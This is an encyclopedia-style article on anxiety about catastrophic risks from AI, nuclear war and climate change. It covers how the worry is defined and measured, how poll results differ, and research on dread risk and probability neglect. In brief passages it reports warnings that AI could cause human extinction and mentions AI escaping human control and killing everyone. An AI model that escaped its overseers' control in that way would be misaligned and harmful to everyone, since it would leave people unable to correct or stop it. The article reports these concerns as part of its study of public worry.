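# Anxiety about catastrophic risks: why people worry about AI, nuclear war and climate change, and when the worry is rational

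## Fear, worry and anxiety about large-scale catastrophe

Catastrophic-risk anxiety is persistent unease, with or without bodily symptoms, about a possible disaster that could kill many millions of people or cause civilisation to collapse. Psychologists have studied it under a separate name for each danger. Research on anxiety about nuclear war began during the Cold War, research on climate anxiety in the past two decades, and research on anxiety about artificial intelligence only recently. Catastrophic-risk anxiety is not a medical diagnosis, and researchers do not agree on where ordinary worry stops and anxiety starts.

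Molly Kinder was walking home from her children's elementary school when she saw posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction, and she stopped where she was (Shammas, 2026, *Parents confront a new fear*, CNN). Another parent who read the same posts and lay awake that night would probably say she was scared, but she might be experiencing several different things, and it helps to distinguish them.

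She may not be afraid in the strict sense. In *Fear, Pathology, and Feelings of Agency*, Kurth and Pihkala use "fear" only for the response to an imminent threat to something a person cares about, the kind that makes people fight, flee or freeze. Anxiety is the response to uncertainty about a threat that is not imminent. That describes her case better, because what she dreads might come in ten years or never, in a form nobody can describe. Her anxiety also has no obvious end, whereas fear of a stranger on the stairs ends when the stranger leaves.

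*Coming to terms with climate change*, a glossary of the field by Niedzwiedz, Olsen and colleagues (2024), describes climate worry as verbal thought, rather than mental images, about what may happen and what would follow from it. The parent's worry is a loop of sentences: "What if they are right? What if my daughter never turns twenty? Should we move?" Anxiety is broader. According to Gezer, Yıldırım and İlhan (2025), in *Reliability generalization meta-analysis of the Climate Change Worry Scale*, it also includes feelings such as nervousness, bodily signs such as nausea and sweating, and changes in behaviour such as broken sleep. A person can therefore worry a good deal without being anxious. Gezer and colleagues say worry can lead to anxiety when it becomes chronic and is accompanied by physical symptoms such as a faster heartbeat and tense muscles.

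Concern is a judgement that something matters and may go badly, with little distress attached. The parent's husband may agree with her about every fact and vote accordingly, yet sleep soundly beside her. Researchers often blur the distinction between concern and worry, and the glossary treats the two together.

Grief is about a loss that has already begun. Ecological grief is mourning for species, ecosystems and landscapes that are disappearing. The philosopher Glenn Albrecht coined "solastalgia" for a kind of homesickness people feel when they have not moved but their home has changed around them. Although the parent has lost nobody to AI, she may mourn the future she had taken for granted for her children. This is close to grief, but the loss will happen only if a prediction is right.

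### Three dangers of different kinds

A crisis could become a nuclear war within a day. The weapons already exist, and the destruction two of them caused in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 is well known. But a nuclear war may never happen. People who lay awake fearing one during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 may have judged the risk correctly, even though no war followed.

Climate change is gradual and has already begun. Heatwaves, wildfires, storms and floods are growing more frequent and more intense, and Niedzwiedz and colleagues describe disabling distress in Tuvalu, a Pacific island state where people must adapt to a rising sea. How bad climate change will get, and for whom, is uncertain. "Climate anxiety" can cover an islander's fear of the next flood, a farmer's grief, and the unease a student living far away feels about 2070.

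An AI catastrophe has no precedent from which to estimate its frequency. Laypeople therefore mostly have to decide whom to believe, and their sources disagree sharply. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems (Fortune, 2026). Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story that its product could destroy humanity.

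The three dangers also differ in what people think is at stake. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill many millions of people or cause civilisation to collapse. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Even a war that killed 99 per cent of eight billion people, by far the worst event in history, would leave 80 million survivors, more than the population of France. The recent AI warnings are explicitly about extinction, whereas a person who fears nuclear war or climate change may have either outcome in mind. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who worries that there will be no future generations, but hardly at all to someone who fears her own death.

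### Where the names came from

"Nuclear anxiety" is a Cold War term for the fear of nuclear war and its consequences, used largely about children. In 1983 two adolescents described their fears to a committee of the US House of Representatives, and the following year Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, spoke of young Americans' "nuclear nightmares". In a 1985 article, Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn argued that the political left was frightening children for its own ends, and that researchers were producing the anxiety they claimed to find by making children think about the bomb. Critics called the article unscientific, and other researchers found no link between nuclear anxiety and political preference. The objection to the research method has held up better, because asking people about a catastrophe does make them think about it.

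The term "eco-anxiety" dates from 1997, when a public-health researcher used it, but scholars usually credit Albrecht, who defined it as a chronic fear of environmental doom. There are more than ten distinct ways of defining and measuring it, according to *Psychological impact of climate change emergency*. Many writers use it interchangeably with "climate anxiety", but *Eco-anxiety as a public health imperative* points out that it is strictly a broader term, since it also covers pollution and the loss of species.

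"AI anxiety" is the most misleading of the three names, because in research it has usually meant something other than fear of catastrophe. The standard instrument, Wang and Wang's AI Anxiety Scale, has 21 items under four headings, none of which is extinction. Eight items are about learning to use AI and six are about losing one's job to it. The other seven fall under "sociotechnical blindness" and "AI configuration", and researchers disagree about what those labels mean. For example, *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* describes AI configuration as unease about human-like machines, while *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* describes it as worry about malfunctions.

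The word "existential" can also refer to worth and purpose rather than extinction. *AI and Existential Dread* (Edgington and Nelson, 2026) describes teenagers who feel replaceable after watching a machine write a better essay. Therapists use similar language loosely. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), Mark Wilkes speaks of "techistential dread", the disorientation of not knowing whether an advance will help or hurt, and Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, reports that fears about AI are now a regular part of the working day. Some of those clients presumably fear extinction and others fear redundancy, but headlines about "AI anxiety" rarely make clear which fear they mean.

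### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers can't observe anxiety directly, so they ask people to rate statements and add up or average the ratings. The choice of statements therefore determines what the score measures.

| Questionnaire | Items | What respondents report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Anxiety Scale (Clayton and Karazsia, 2020) | 13 | Trouble with thinking, emotion and daily functioning | Nightmares about climate change |
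| Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale | 13 | How often symptoms have bothered them | "Difficulty working and/or studying" |
| Climate Change Worry Scale (Stewart, 2021) | 10 | Worried thoughts about the climate | Thoughts about the consequences of a changing climate |
| Eco-worry scale | 5 | How often and how strongly they worry | "I worry about the environmental crisis more than other people" |
| Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire (Newcomb, 1986) | 15 | Opinions and feelings about nuclear power and weapons | Reluctance to raise a child under the threat of nuclear war |
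| Existential Anxiety Questionnaire, adapted to AI | 13 | Yes or no to general statements about death, fate, guilt and meaning | "I know life has meaning" |

The American psychologist Michael Newcomb gave the nuclear questionnaire to 722 young adults. It covers depression and feeling unsafe, but also whether nuclear power plants are cost-efficient and whether the United States should supply them to other countries. Newcomb sorted the items into nuclear concern, nuclear support, fear of the future and nuclear denial. Only the fear items come close to what people would now call anxiety.

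The AI version in the last row has a more serious flaw. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) took a general questionnaire on existential anxiety, put a phrase about recent AI development in front of each statement, and surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia recruited through social media. Its headline figure is that 96 per cent feared death in connection with AI. But the statements are about death, guilt and emptiness in general, and none mentions extinction or any harm that AI might do. The figure evidently counts anyone who gave an anxious answer to at least one of the two death items, since the shares for the individual items were only 90 and 62 per cent. And 143 of the 300 said they were unaware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT, so they were probably reporting how they feel about dying rather than dread of something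 they had not heard of.

The climate scales are better built, but their results still differ greatly depending on whether the items cover symptoms or worry. Anyone who takes climate change seriously can readily agree that it worries them. To score high on a symptom scale, they must also have slept badly, cried or failed to finish their work, and attribute this to climate change. Most people do not meet these conditions, so average scores are low. Other researchers have also pointed out that the items on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale cover impairment rather than the feeling itself. Someone who felt dread every morning but functioned well at work could score close to the minimum.

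Wording also matters. In one item on the Hogg scale, people report how often they have been bothered by feeling anxious about the impact of their behaviour on the Earth. The eco-worry scale has almost the same item, but with "concerned" instead of "anxious", and people report how strongly they feel it.

Vecina, Alonso-Ferres and Díaz-Silveira (2025), in *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry?*, gave both of these scales to 1,911 people in Spain, a sample representative by age, gender and place of residence, to test whether eco-anxiety adds anything to the simpler idea of eco-worry. To make eco-anxiety easier to detect, they asked about the past six months instead of the past two weeks, and looked separately at 107 environmental activists, whom they expected to be the most anxious.

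Average eco-anxiety was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and average eco-worry was 3.51. The team labelled a person's average score "severe" if it was 3.67 or more, a cutoff that marks the top third of the scale and has no clinical standing. By that rule, 6.1 per cent of the sample had severe eco-anxiety and 44.6 per cent had severe eco-worry. A journalist could truthfully report either number as the share of Spaniards in serious distress about the environment, depending on the scale.

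Vecina and colleagues then tested how well each score predicted willingness to act, that is, to take up new habits, consume less and accept restrictions. Among people with no interest in joining an environmental group, eco-anxiety alone explained 7 per cent of the variation in willingness, and adding eco-worry explained another 31 per cent. Among the activists, eco-anxiety explained none of it and eco-worry explained 30 per cent. Eco-worry also had a weak positive link with life satisfaction, through willingness to act, while eco-anxiety had none. The team concluded that eco-anxiety adds nothing to eco-worry except an alarm signal, and that to speak of anxiety is to treat a useful response as an illness.

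The first half of that conclusion is firmer than the second. Both the worry scale and the willingness scale consist largely of statements that anyone with green sympathies will endorse, so this overlap probably explains part of the strong link between them. The survey also measured willingness rather than behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that a single survey cannot establish that worry causes anything. Its claim to have found no eco-anxiety among activists rests on their average score of 2.94, just below the midpoint of the scale. But a quarter of the activists were in the severe band, compared with 2.6 per cent of the least committed group. That is only about 27 people, but it looks like a minority with real symptoms, which the average hides.

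### Three meanings of "is it rational?"

None of these scales can show whether respondents are right to worry. Someone could get the top score on the Hogg scale whether the climate was in grave danger or perfectly safe. Yet people routinely go from describing symptoms to judging whether the worry is reasonable. Kurth and Pihkala cite research by Maria Ojala, who found that the vast majority of teachers she studied regarded their pupils' negative emotions about climate change as irrational. The teachers could have meant that climate change is not that dangerous, that being upset does no good, or that the children were unwell.

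When a parent lies awake worrying about AI, there are three separate questions about her worry, and the answers can differ. The first is whether it fits the facts, meaning whether AI is as likely to do terrible harm as she fears. The second is whether it helps, either by improving her life or by leading her to do something that lowers the danger. The third is whether it has become an illness, which depends on things like how long it has lasted and how it has affected her sleep and work. She might be right about AI and still be making herself ill to no purpose, while a neighbour who badly misjudges the odds might feel fine and do something useful, such as writing to a legislator.

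Specialists also treat whether worry is justified and whether it is healthy as one question. Niedzwiedz and colleagues, for example, relay the common view that climate anxiety is a "justifiable and healthy" response. Calling it justifiable is a claim about the climate and calling it healthy is a claim about the person, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

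## How many people worry, and how strongly

Depending on the study, 18 to 90 per cent of young people are anxious, worried, concerned or distressed about climate change. Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz (2026), in *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, found this range across 51 studies with more than 251,000 participants and attributed it to inconsistent definitions and questionnaires. Polls about AI vary almost as much. A percentage therefore means little without knowing the question, who was asked, and the answer options.

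### Climate change

The most quoted figures come from Hickman and colleagues (2021), who surveyed over 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Seventy-five per cent said the future frightened them, and 45 per cent said their worries about climate change were harming their daily lives. In a later US study of 15,793 people in the same age group, 43 per cent thought climate change was affecting their mental health, and 38 per cent thought their feelings about it were getting in the way of daily life.

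Ogunbode, Player and colleagues (2025) cite both studies in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, but their own surveys produced a figure roughly a sixth as large. They gave the Climate Change Anxiety Scale to 461 students at three English universities and 400 members of a commercial online panel, all aged 18 to 25 and living in the UK. Of these, 6.5 per cent of the students and 7.8 per cent of the panel scored "moderate" or "severe", with one person in each group scoring "severe". The average score was 1.4 on a scale that starts at 1.

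Much of the gap comes from how the scale is scored. It averages 13 items, and "moderate" begins at 2.34 out of 5. Suppose someone strongly agrees with four items, including that thinking about climate change makes it hard to sleep and hard to have fun with friends, and strongly disagrees with the other nine. Their average is 2.23, which counts as mild. The same person would probably have told Hickman's team, truthfully, that their daily life was suffering.

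How a study recruits people may also affect its results. Ogunbode and colleagues advertised a study of anxiety and mental health and explained their interest in climate only at the end, so people with strong feelings about the climate had no special reason to sign up. The Spanish survey by Vecina and colleagues showed that older samples don't score high on symptom scales either.

Most of this research also covers climate change and little else. Ogunbode and colleagues measured loneliness, financial anxiety, health anxiety and worry about COVID-19 as well. Climate anxiety on its own was associated with poorer mental health and worse insomnia, but these links shrank greatly or disappeared once the analysis included the other stressors. Loneliness was the best predictor of poor mental health, and financial anxiety was the best predictor of insomnia. In a 2025 UK poll, 2,307 people aged 16 to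 29 were asked what made them nervous, anxious or on edge. Money ranked first of 13 issues, and climate and the environment ranked last.

A young adult can be frightened by climate change and still worry more about the rent. Ogunbode and colleagues also reanalysed a survey of 539 young British adults, comparing how often each person worried about climate change with how often they worried about seven other things, such as money, studies and relationships. Climate change was the most frequent worry for 13.8 per cent, or about one in seven.

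Researchers know less about children, as only three of the 51 studies in the review by Rodney-Wolf and colleagues included any under ten. In a UK survey of over 2,000 people aged 8 to 16, three in five worried about how climate change would affect their lives and one in five had had bad dreams about it. The review also has little evidence from some of the places where climate change will do the most harm, since 22 of its studies took place in Europe and four in Africa.

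### Nuclear war

In the 1980s, researchers in many countries asked schoolchildren and students about nuclear war. In 1985, students in Ontario mentioned it more often than any other concern, as did children and teenagers in a national survey in Finland. In studies published in 1986, it ranked first among the concerns of northern European students and second or third among those of North Americans. Young people in Colombia, which had no nuclear weapons, also worried about it.

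Any teenager who sees "nuclear war" on a list will recognise it as something terrible, even one who would not have thought of it unaided. Prompting therefore raises the count, as Adelson and Finn objected. Results in which young people named the danger themselves, as they appear to have done in the Finnish ones, are harder to dismiss than a high place on a researcher's list.

Some studies also tried to measure how strongly people worried. Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who studied American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984, separated concern about the nuclear threat from despair about it. Concern was rarely associated with worse mental health, but despair was, and its effects were lasting though manageable. A figure for how many teenagers "worried about the bomb" combines the two groups.

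Little research on fear of nuclear war has been done since the Cold War, so there is no good series of surveys showing how far the fear fell after 1990. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the war with Iran in 2026 revived interest in the subject but did not lead to surveys comparable to those of the 1980s. There are, however, polls about human extinction. YouGov (2025), a polling company that questions volunteers from its own online panel, asked 1,128 US adults to choose up to three of the most likely causes from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, ahead of climate change (34), a pandemic (26), an asteroid (22) and AI (16). People under 30 were the age group most likely to choose nuclear war, at 61 per cent, though none of them is old enough to remember the Cold War.

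Even more people say they are worried when asked directly. In another YouGov poll, about 70 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race. But both polls asked about extinction, which a nuclear war might well not cause, so people who expect to die in a war that others survive had no good way to say so.

### Artificial intelligence

Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity since 2023, but rarely in the same words. In the earliest large poll, YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were. In a poll for Yahoo News, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), YouGov asked how likely they thought it was. The magazine The Argument also asked about likelihood, and its results are in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In September 2026, days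 after AI insiders' warnings of extinction spread online, the London firm Public First asked on behalf of POLITICO how great the risk was, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked about concern, as YouGov had in 2023. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked about the speed of AI development rather than extinction, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

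| What respondents said | When, and who | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | August 2025, 1,128 adults | 16% | YouGov |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 27% | Jain |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2023, 20,810 adults | 46% | YouGov |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | October 2025, 1,770 adults | 53% | SmarterArticles |
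| There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | September 2026, 2,064 adults | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| AI is developing too quickly | September 2026, 2,140 adults | 64% | Labow |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026, adults | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The change in opinion over these years can't explain the differences in the table. The poll in which 27 per cent called extinction likely came seven months after the one in which 53 per cent called the destruction of humanity likely. Either Americans became much less worried in the first half of 2026, and there is no sign of that in other polls, or the results differ because of the questions and samples. "Destroy humanity" is a looser phrase than "go extinct", and some people may have taken it to include AI ruining society without killing everyone.

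The size of the majority also depends on which answers are counted. In the POLITICO poll, 17 per cent called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Without the "moderate" answers, the total falls from 63 to 37 per cent. Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. That headline overstates the result, because someone can rate a risk as moderate without feeling terrified.

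Quinnipiac's question was very easy to agree with. It asked about concern that future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, and someone who puts the odds at one in a thousand can honestly say yes. "Concerned" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the outcome would be dreadful, which nearly everybody believes, or that it is likely enough to worry about. Not everyone who said yes was thinking of rogue machines, either. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents.

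Polls that repeat the same question give the best evidence of how worry changes over time. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent of people were concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was 43 per cent that November, and it fell to 36 per cent in a late 2024 survey with the same wording, which MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes. YouGov reported that it rose again during 2025.

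### Samples that choose themselves

AP-NORC's panel is probability-based: NORC picks households at random and invites them to join. Volunteer panels such as YouGov's are cheaper, and YouGov weights the answers to match the population by age, race, education, past vote and other traits. Weighting works reasonably well when volunteers resemble other people of the same age and background, but it helps less if people who join online panels are unusually comfortable with technology.

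The Saudi study by Alkhalifah and colleagues lacked even that protection. It recruited through social media, and people with no feelings about AI had little reason to fill in the online form, so the study's figure of 96 per cent is not a usable estimate for Saudi Arabia or anywhere else.

At the other extreme, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which most participants rejected statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano recruited 402 US residents through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had half of them talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering. They concluded that extreme negative attitudes were not the norm. Because the participants were mostly between 25 and 44 and earned money online, they were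 probably friendlier to technology than Americans in general. They also answered in June 2023, nearly three years before the article appeared. Fewer than half of YouGov's much larger sample were concerned about extinction at that time, so the study conflicts with the later polls less than it seems to.

### What a "yes" measures

Jain's poll for The Argument is the most informative of these because it asked the same voters about both the risk of extinction from AI and the issues that mattered most to them. It found that 27 per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. In all, 25 per cent of voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

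Voters who told the pollster that AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than other voters to name it as a top issue. Roughly one in thirteen of them did (about 2 per cent of all voters), compared with about one in eighteen of everybody else. The figures are so heavily rounded that the difference could easily be nothing.

When voters can choose only two issues, prices and healthcare leave little room for others, and a voter may believe in a danger without thinking that any politician can reduce it. Many of these voters probably had no settled opinion until somebody asked, and then gave the answer that seemed to fit what they had heard. It would be a mistake to call that lying. A survey question also gets people to consider a worry by itself for a few seconds, while an unprompted worry has to compete with everything else in their lives.

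Gallup chose the 16 worries in its March 2026 survey and did not include AI, so respondents could not have picked it, however frightened they were. SmarterArticles goes too far when it treats AI's absence from the list as a sign of public indifference.

When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to tick any words that described how they felt about advances in AI, 54 per cent ticked "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 38 per cent "skeptical". Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026, and that the share who were angry had risen from 19 to 30 per cent since late 2024. Both polls cover feelings about AI in general, so worry about a job or a child's homework counts as much as worry about catastrophe.

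The polls about AI and extinction also have no equivalent of the climate symptom scales. If anyone had asked the POLITICO sample about lost sleep and unfinished work, the 63 per cent might have shrunk as drastically as Hickman's 45 per cent did. A figure of a few per cent with real symptoms would be consistent with the climate evidence, but it is only a guess.

### Who worries most

Young people worry more than older people about most of these dangers, but the size of the gap varies. In YouGov's 2025 extinction poll, 49 per cent of people under 30 chose climate change, against 25 per cent of those aged 45 to 64. For AI, the figures were 21 per cent of people under 30 and 11 per cent of those over 65. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports rising concern among the young, though much of it is about jobs.

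The difference between the sexes is smaller and less consistent than people often assume. Among Ogunbode's students, 7.3 per cent of the women and none of the men had moderate or severe climate anxiety, but there were only 49 men. In the other sample, which had almost equal numbers of men and women, the figure was slightly higher for men, at 8.2 per cent against 7.4. Newcomb found in the 1980s that men were less inclined than women to report anxiety about nuclear war and more inclined to deny the threat, and suggested machismo as a reason. If he was right, part of any gap comes from men being less willing to admit anxiety. The website Clearer Thinking found that demographic factors explained only 8 per cent of the variation in concern about AI. Only being a woman and being spiritual made a noticeable difference, and their effects were modest.

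American liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent in September 2026. The political gap over climate change was much wider in 2025, when 56 per cent of Democrats and 12 per cent of Republicans named it as a likely cause of extinction. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to name nuclear war (56 and 55 per cent).

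In Guingrich and Graziano's study, people who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions easily and often, also had a more negative view of AI's effects on the world, as did lonelier people. People with more self-esteem and social confidence were more hopeful. Because the study measured everything at the same time, it can't show whether loneliness makes people gloomy about AI or lonely people are gloomier about everything.

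The evidence is mixed on whether people who are more familiar with AI worry less about it. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who were at ease with technology felt better about AI. But in the YouGov poll that asked about nuclear weapons, 63 per cent of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. These findings are compatible, because someone may enjoy a chatbot and still fear what its successors will do. The two groups in the poll were equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything.

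### The mood of a period

Fear of extinction also varies between eras. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) describes an "existential mood" as a public mood that comes from what people take for granted about whether humanity can die out, how likely that is, whether it could happen soon, and what could cause it. Torres argues that for most of Western history, nearly everybody assumed humanity was indestructible. That changed in the nineteenth century, especially after physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics in the early 1850s and concluded that the Earth would one day be too cold to live on. H. G. Wells brought the idea to a wide public in *The Time Machine* (1895), and Bertrand Russell was still lamenting it in 1903.

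That mood was bleak, but the expected doom was millions of years away. Torres's evidence for it also comes mostly from the writing of poets, novelists and scientists, which shows little about how a Victorian factory worker felt. Modern polls can at least cover the general public. In the YouGov poll about nuclear weapons and AI, 51 per cent of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years.

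Polls also show a change in what people expect to cause human extinction. In 2016 only 5 per cent of Britons named robots or AI among the three most likely causes, and YouGov (2023) reported that this share had suddenly risen by 10 points after six years of tracking. But when Americans chose from a similar list in 2025, more than three times as many picked nuclear war as AI.

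## Why fear runs ahead of a danger or falls behind it

How much people fear a danger depends only partly on how many people it is likely to kill. Some features, such as novelty and lack of control, make a danger more frightening than its death toll suggests, while others leave people calm about things that could kill millions. Most of the evidence concerns smaller hazards such as power plants, electric shocks and contaminated water, because researchers can't run experiments on disasters that would end civilisation. Applying it to nuclear war, climate change and AI therefore takes some guesswork.

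### Dread risk

In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, surgery, vaccinations and nuclear power. According to *Rating the Risks* (1979), students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Members of a community-service club ranked it eighth, and experts on risk ranked it twentieth.

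The experts' ratings followed the number of deaths per year so closely that the team concluded experts meant only annual deaths by "risk". Laypeople's ratings followed deaths only loosely, and misjudging the death tolls doesn't fully explain why. When the team asked how many people each of the 30 items killed in an average year, the students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest figure.

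The respondents were partly thinking of a very bad year. When asked to imagine one, almost 40 per cent expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The official Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 immediate deaths, with about a one in two million chance of happening in any given year. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, after reviewers found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in those odds.

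The team also asked people to rate each item on nine qualities, such as whether people accept the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. People rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of all nine, and X-rays, which also involve radiation, as far milder. The ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the team could summarise them with two scales. One is dread, which combines lack of control, gut-level horror and the potential to kill many people at once. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for dangers that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do harm. A dread risk is one that scores high on dread and that people fear more than its death toll predicts.

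A technology's name alone can cause some of this dread. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports that people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and not its name.

Nuclear war is about as dreadful as a danger can be, but it is fairly familiar, since most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima. Climate change probably ranks lower on dread. It kills through heatwaves, floods and failed harvests spread over decades and continents, and individual deaths can rarely be attributed to it. Its cause is invisible and much of its harm is delayed, so it is less familiar than a flood.

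AI is harder to place because the word covers both a machine that escapes human control and kills everyone, which would be near the extreme on both scales, and a chatbot that helps with a tax return, which is familiar, useful and voluntary. Researchers have begun to apply Slovic's approach to AI, for example in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which compares the public's views with those of academic AI experts. Both build on research in which people who consider a technology useful also tend to consider it safe.

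People tend to see riskier technologies as less beneficial, even though they often put up with a dangerous technology because it is useful. The pattern seems to come from a general liking or disliking that affects both judgements. Emir Efendić and colleagues confirmed it in two large studies, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021), in which people who learned that a technology was riskier also judged it less beneficial, and the reverse. AI may be a partial exception, since frequent users of AI tools were more worried than other people in YouGov's poll about extinction.

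### Feeling as a separate route to judgement

In the standard theory of choice, people weigh how bad each possible outcome is by how likely it is, then act on the result. Fear is at most a by-product. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued that fear also influences behaviour directly. They focused on the dread a person feels while thinking about a danger, rather than her prediction of how she would feel if it happened.

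"Risk as Feelings", a 2001 paper by George Loewenstein and colleagues, argues that people's deliberate judgement of a risk depends mainly on its probability and severity. Their feelings also depend on other things, such as how easily they can picture the outcome, how soon it might come and whether they have been through something similar. People's feelings about a danger can therefore differ from their judgement of it, and when that happens they often act on the feelings. People with phobias usually know that the thing they fear is harmless. A sudden bang frightens people before they have worked out what made it, because signals from the ear reach the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, by a route that bypasses the slower cortex.

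Feelings about one subject also affect how people judge the risks of another. Johnson and Tversky found that people who had just read a sad newspaper story gave higher estimates of deaths from unrelated causes such as floods and disease. Grim news about a war could plausibly make an AI catastrophe seem more likely, even though nothing about AI has changed.

Yet people do badly without fear. In a card game devised by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues, players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but occasionally produced losses so large that anyone who stuck with them lost money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a $100 deck, and mostly learned to avoid those decks. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex showed no such reaction and soon went back to the $100 decks after a loss. Many went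 bankrupt, even though they understood the game and wanted to win.

Loewenstein and his co-authors point out that the experimenters had designed the game so that fear led players to the right choice. If the risky decks had paid better in the long run, the patients would have beaten the healthy players. Loewenstein's team suggests that, similarly, fear makes many employees keep their pension savings in safe bonds and earn much less than they would from shares.

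### Probability neglect

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while hardly reacting to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, argues in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that people do this when they feel strong emotion, because they concentrate on the worst case.

The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary experiment that carried either a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent risk. For some people the risk was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

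| What might happen | Payment to avoid a 1% risk | Payment to avoid a 99% risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

The amounts in the table are medians. Someone who weighed outcomes strictly by probability would pay 99 times as much to avoid a 99 per cent risk as to avoid a 1 per cent risk. People came nowhere near that ratio, even for money. They offered a dollar to avoid a 1 per cent risk of losing $20, although the average loss from that risk is only 20 cents. Their offers to avoid the near-certain loss were about right. With the shock, they offered almost as much to avoid a remote possibility as to avoid a near certainty.

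Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear can be out of proportion to a danger because people respond to a mental picture of the outcome. The picture of an electric shock is the same whether its probability is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. In older laboratory studies, volunteers waited through a countdown, at the end of which they might receive a shock. Their hearts beat faster when they expected a stronger shock, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero.

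The later evidence is mixed. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated another study from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, in which 40 people had chosen between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. In the original, 70 per cent chose the kiss when the chance of getting either prize was 1 per cent, and 35 per cent did when it was certain. Among 7,218 new participants, the shares were 47 and 51 per cent, a small difference in the opposite direction. *Many Labs 2* did not retest the shock experiment, but the failure to replicate the kiss result is a reason to be careful with the shock result too.

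Direct follow-ups on frightening outcomes have done better, although some had very few participants. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. When the question only mentioned cancer, the median offer was $25 to remove a risk of one in a million and $100 to remove one in 100,000. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $200 for the smaller risk and $100 for the larger. Each group had fewer than 20 students, so the reversal is probably due to chance. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), they reported that people demanded no more money to face a certain painful shock than to face a 1 per cent chance of one.

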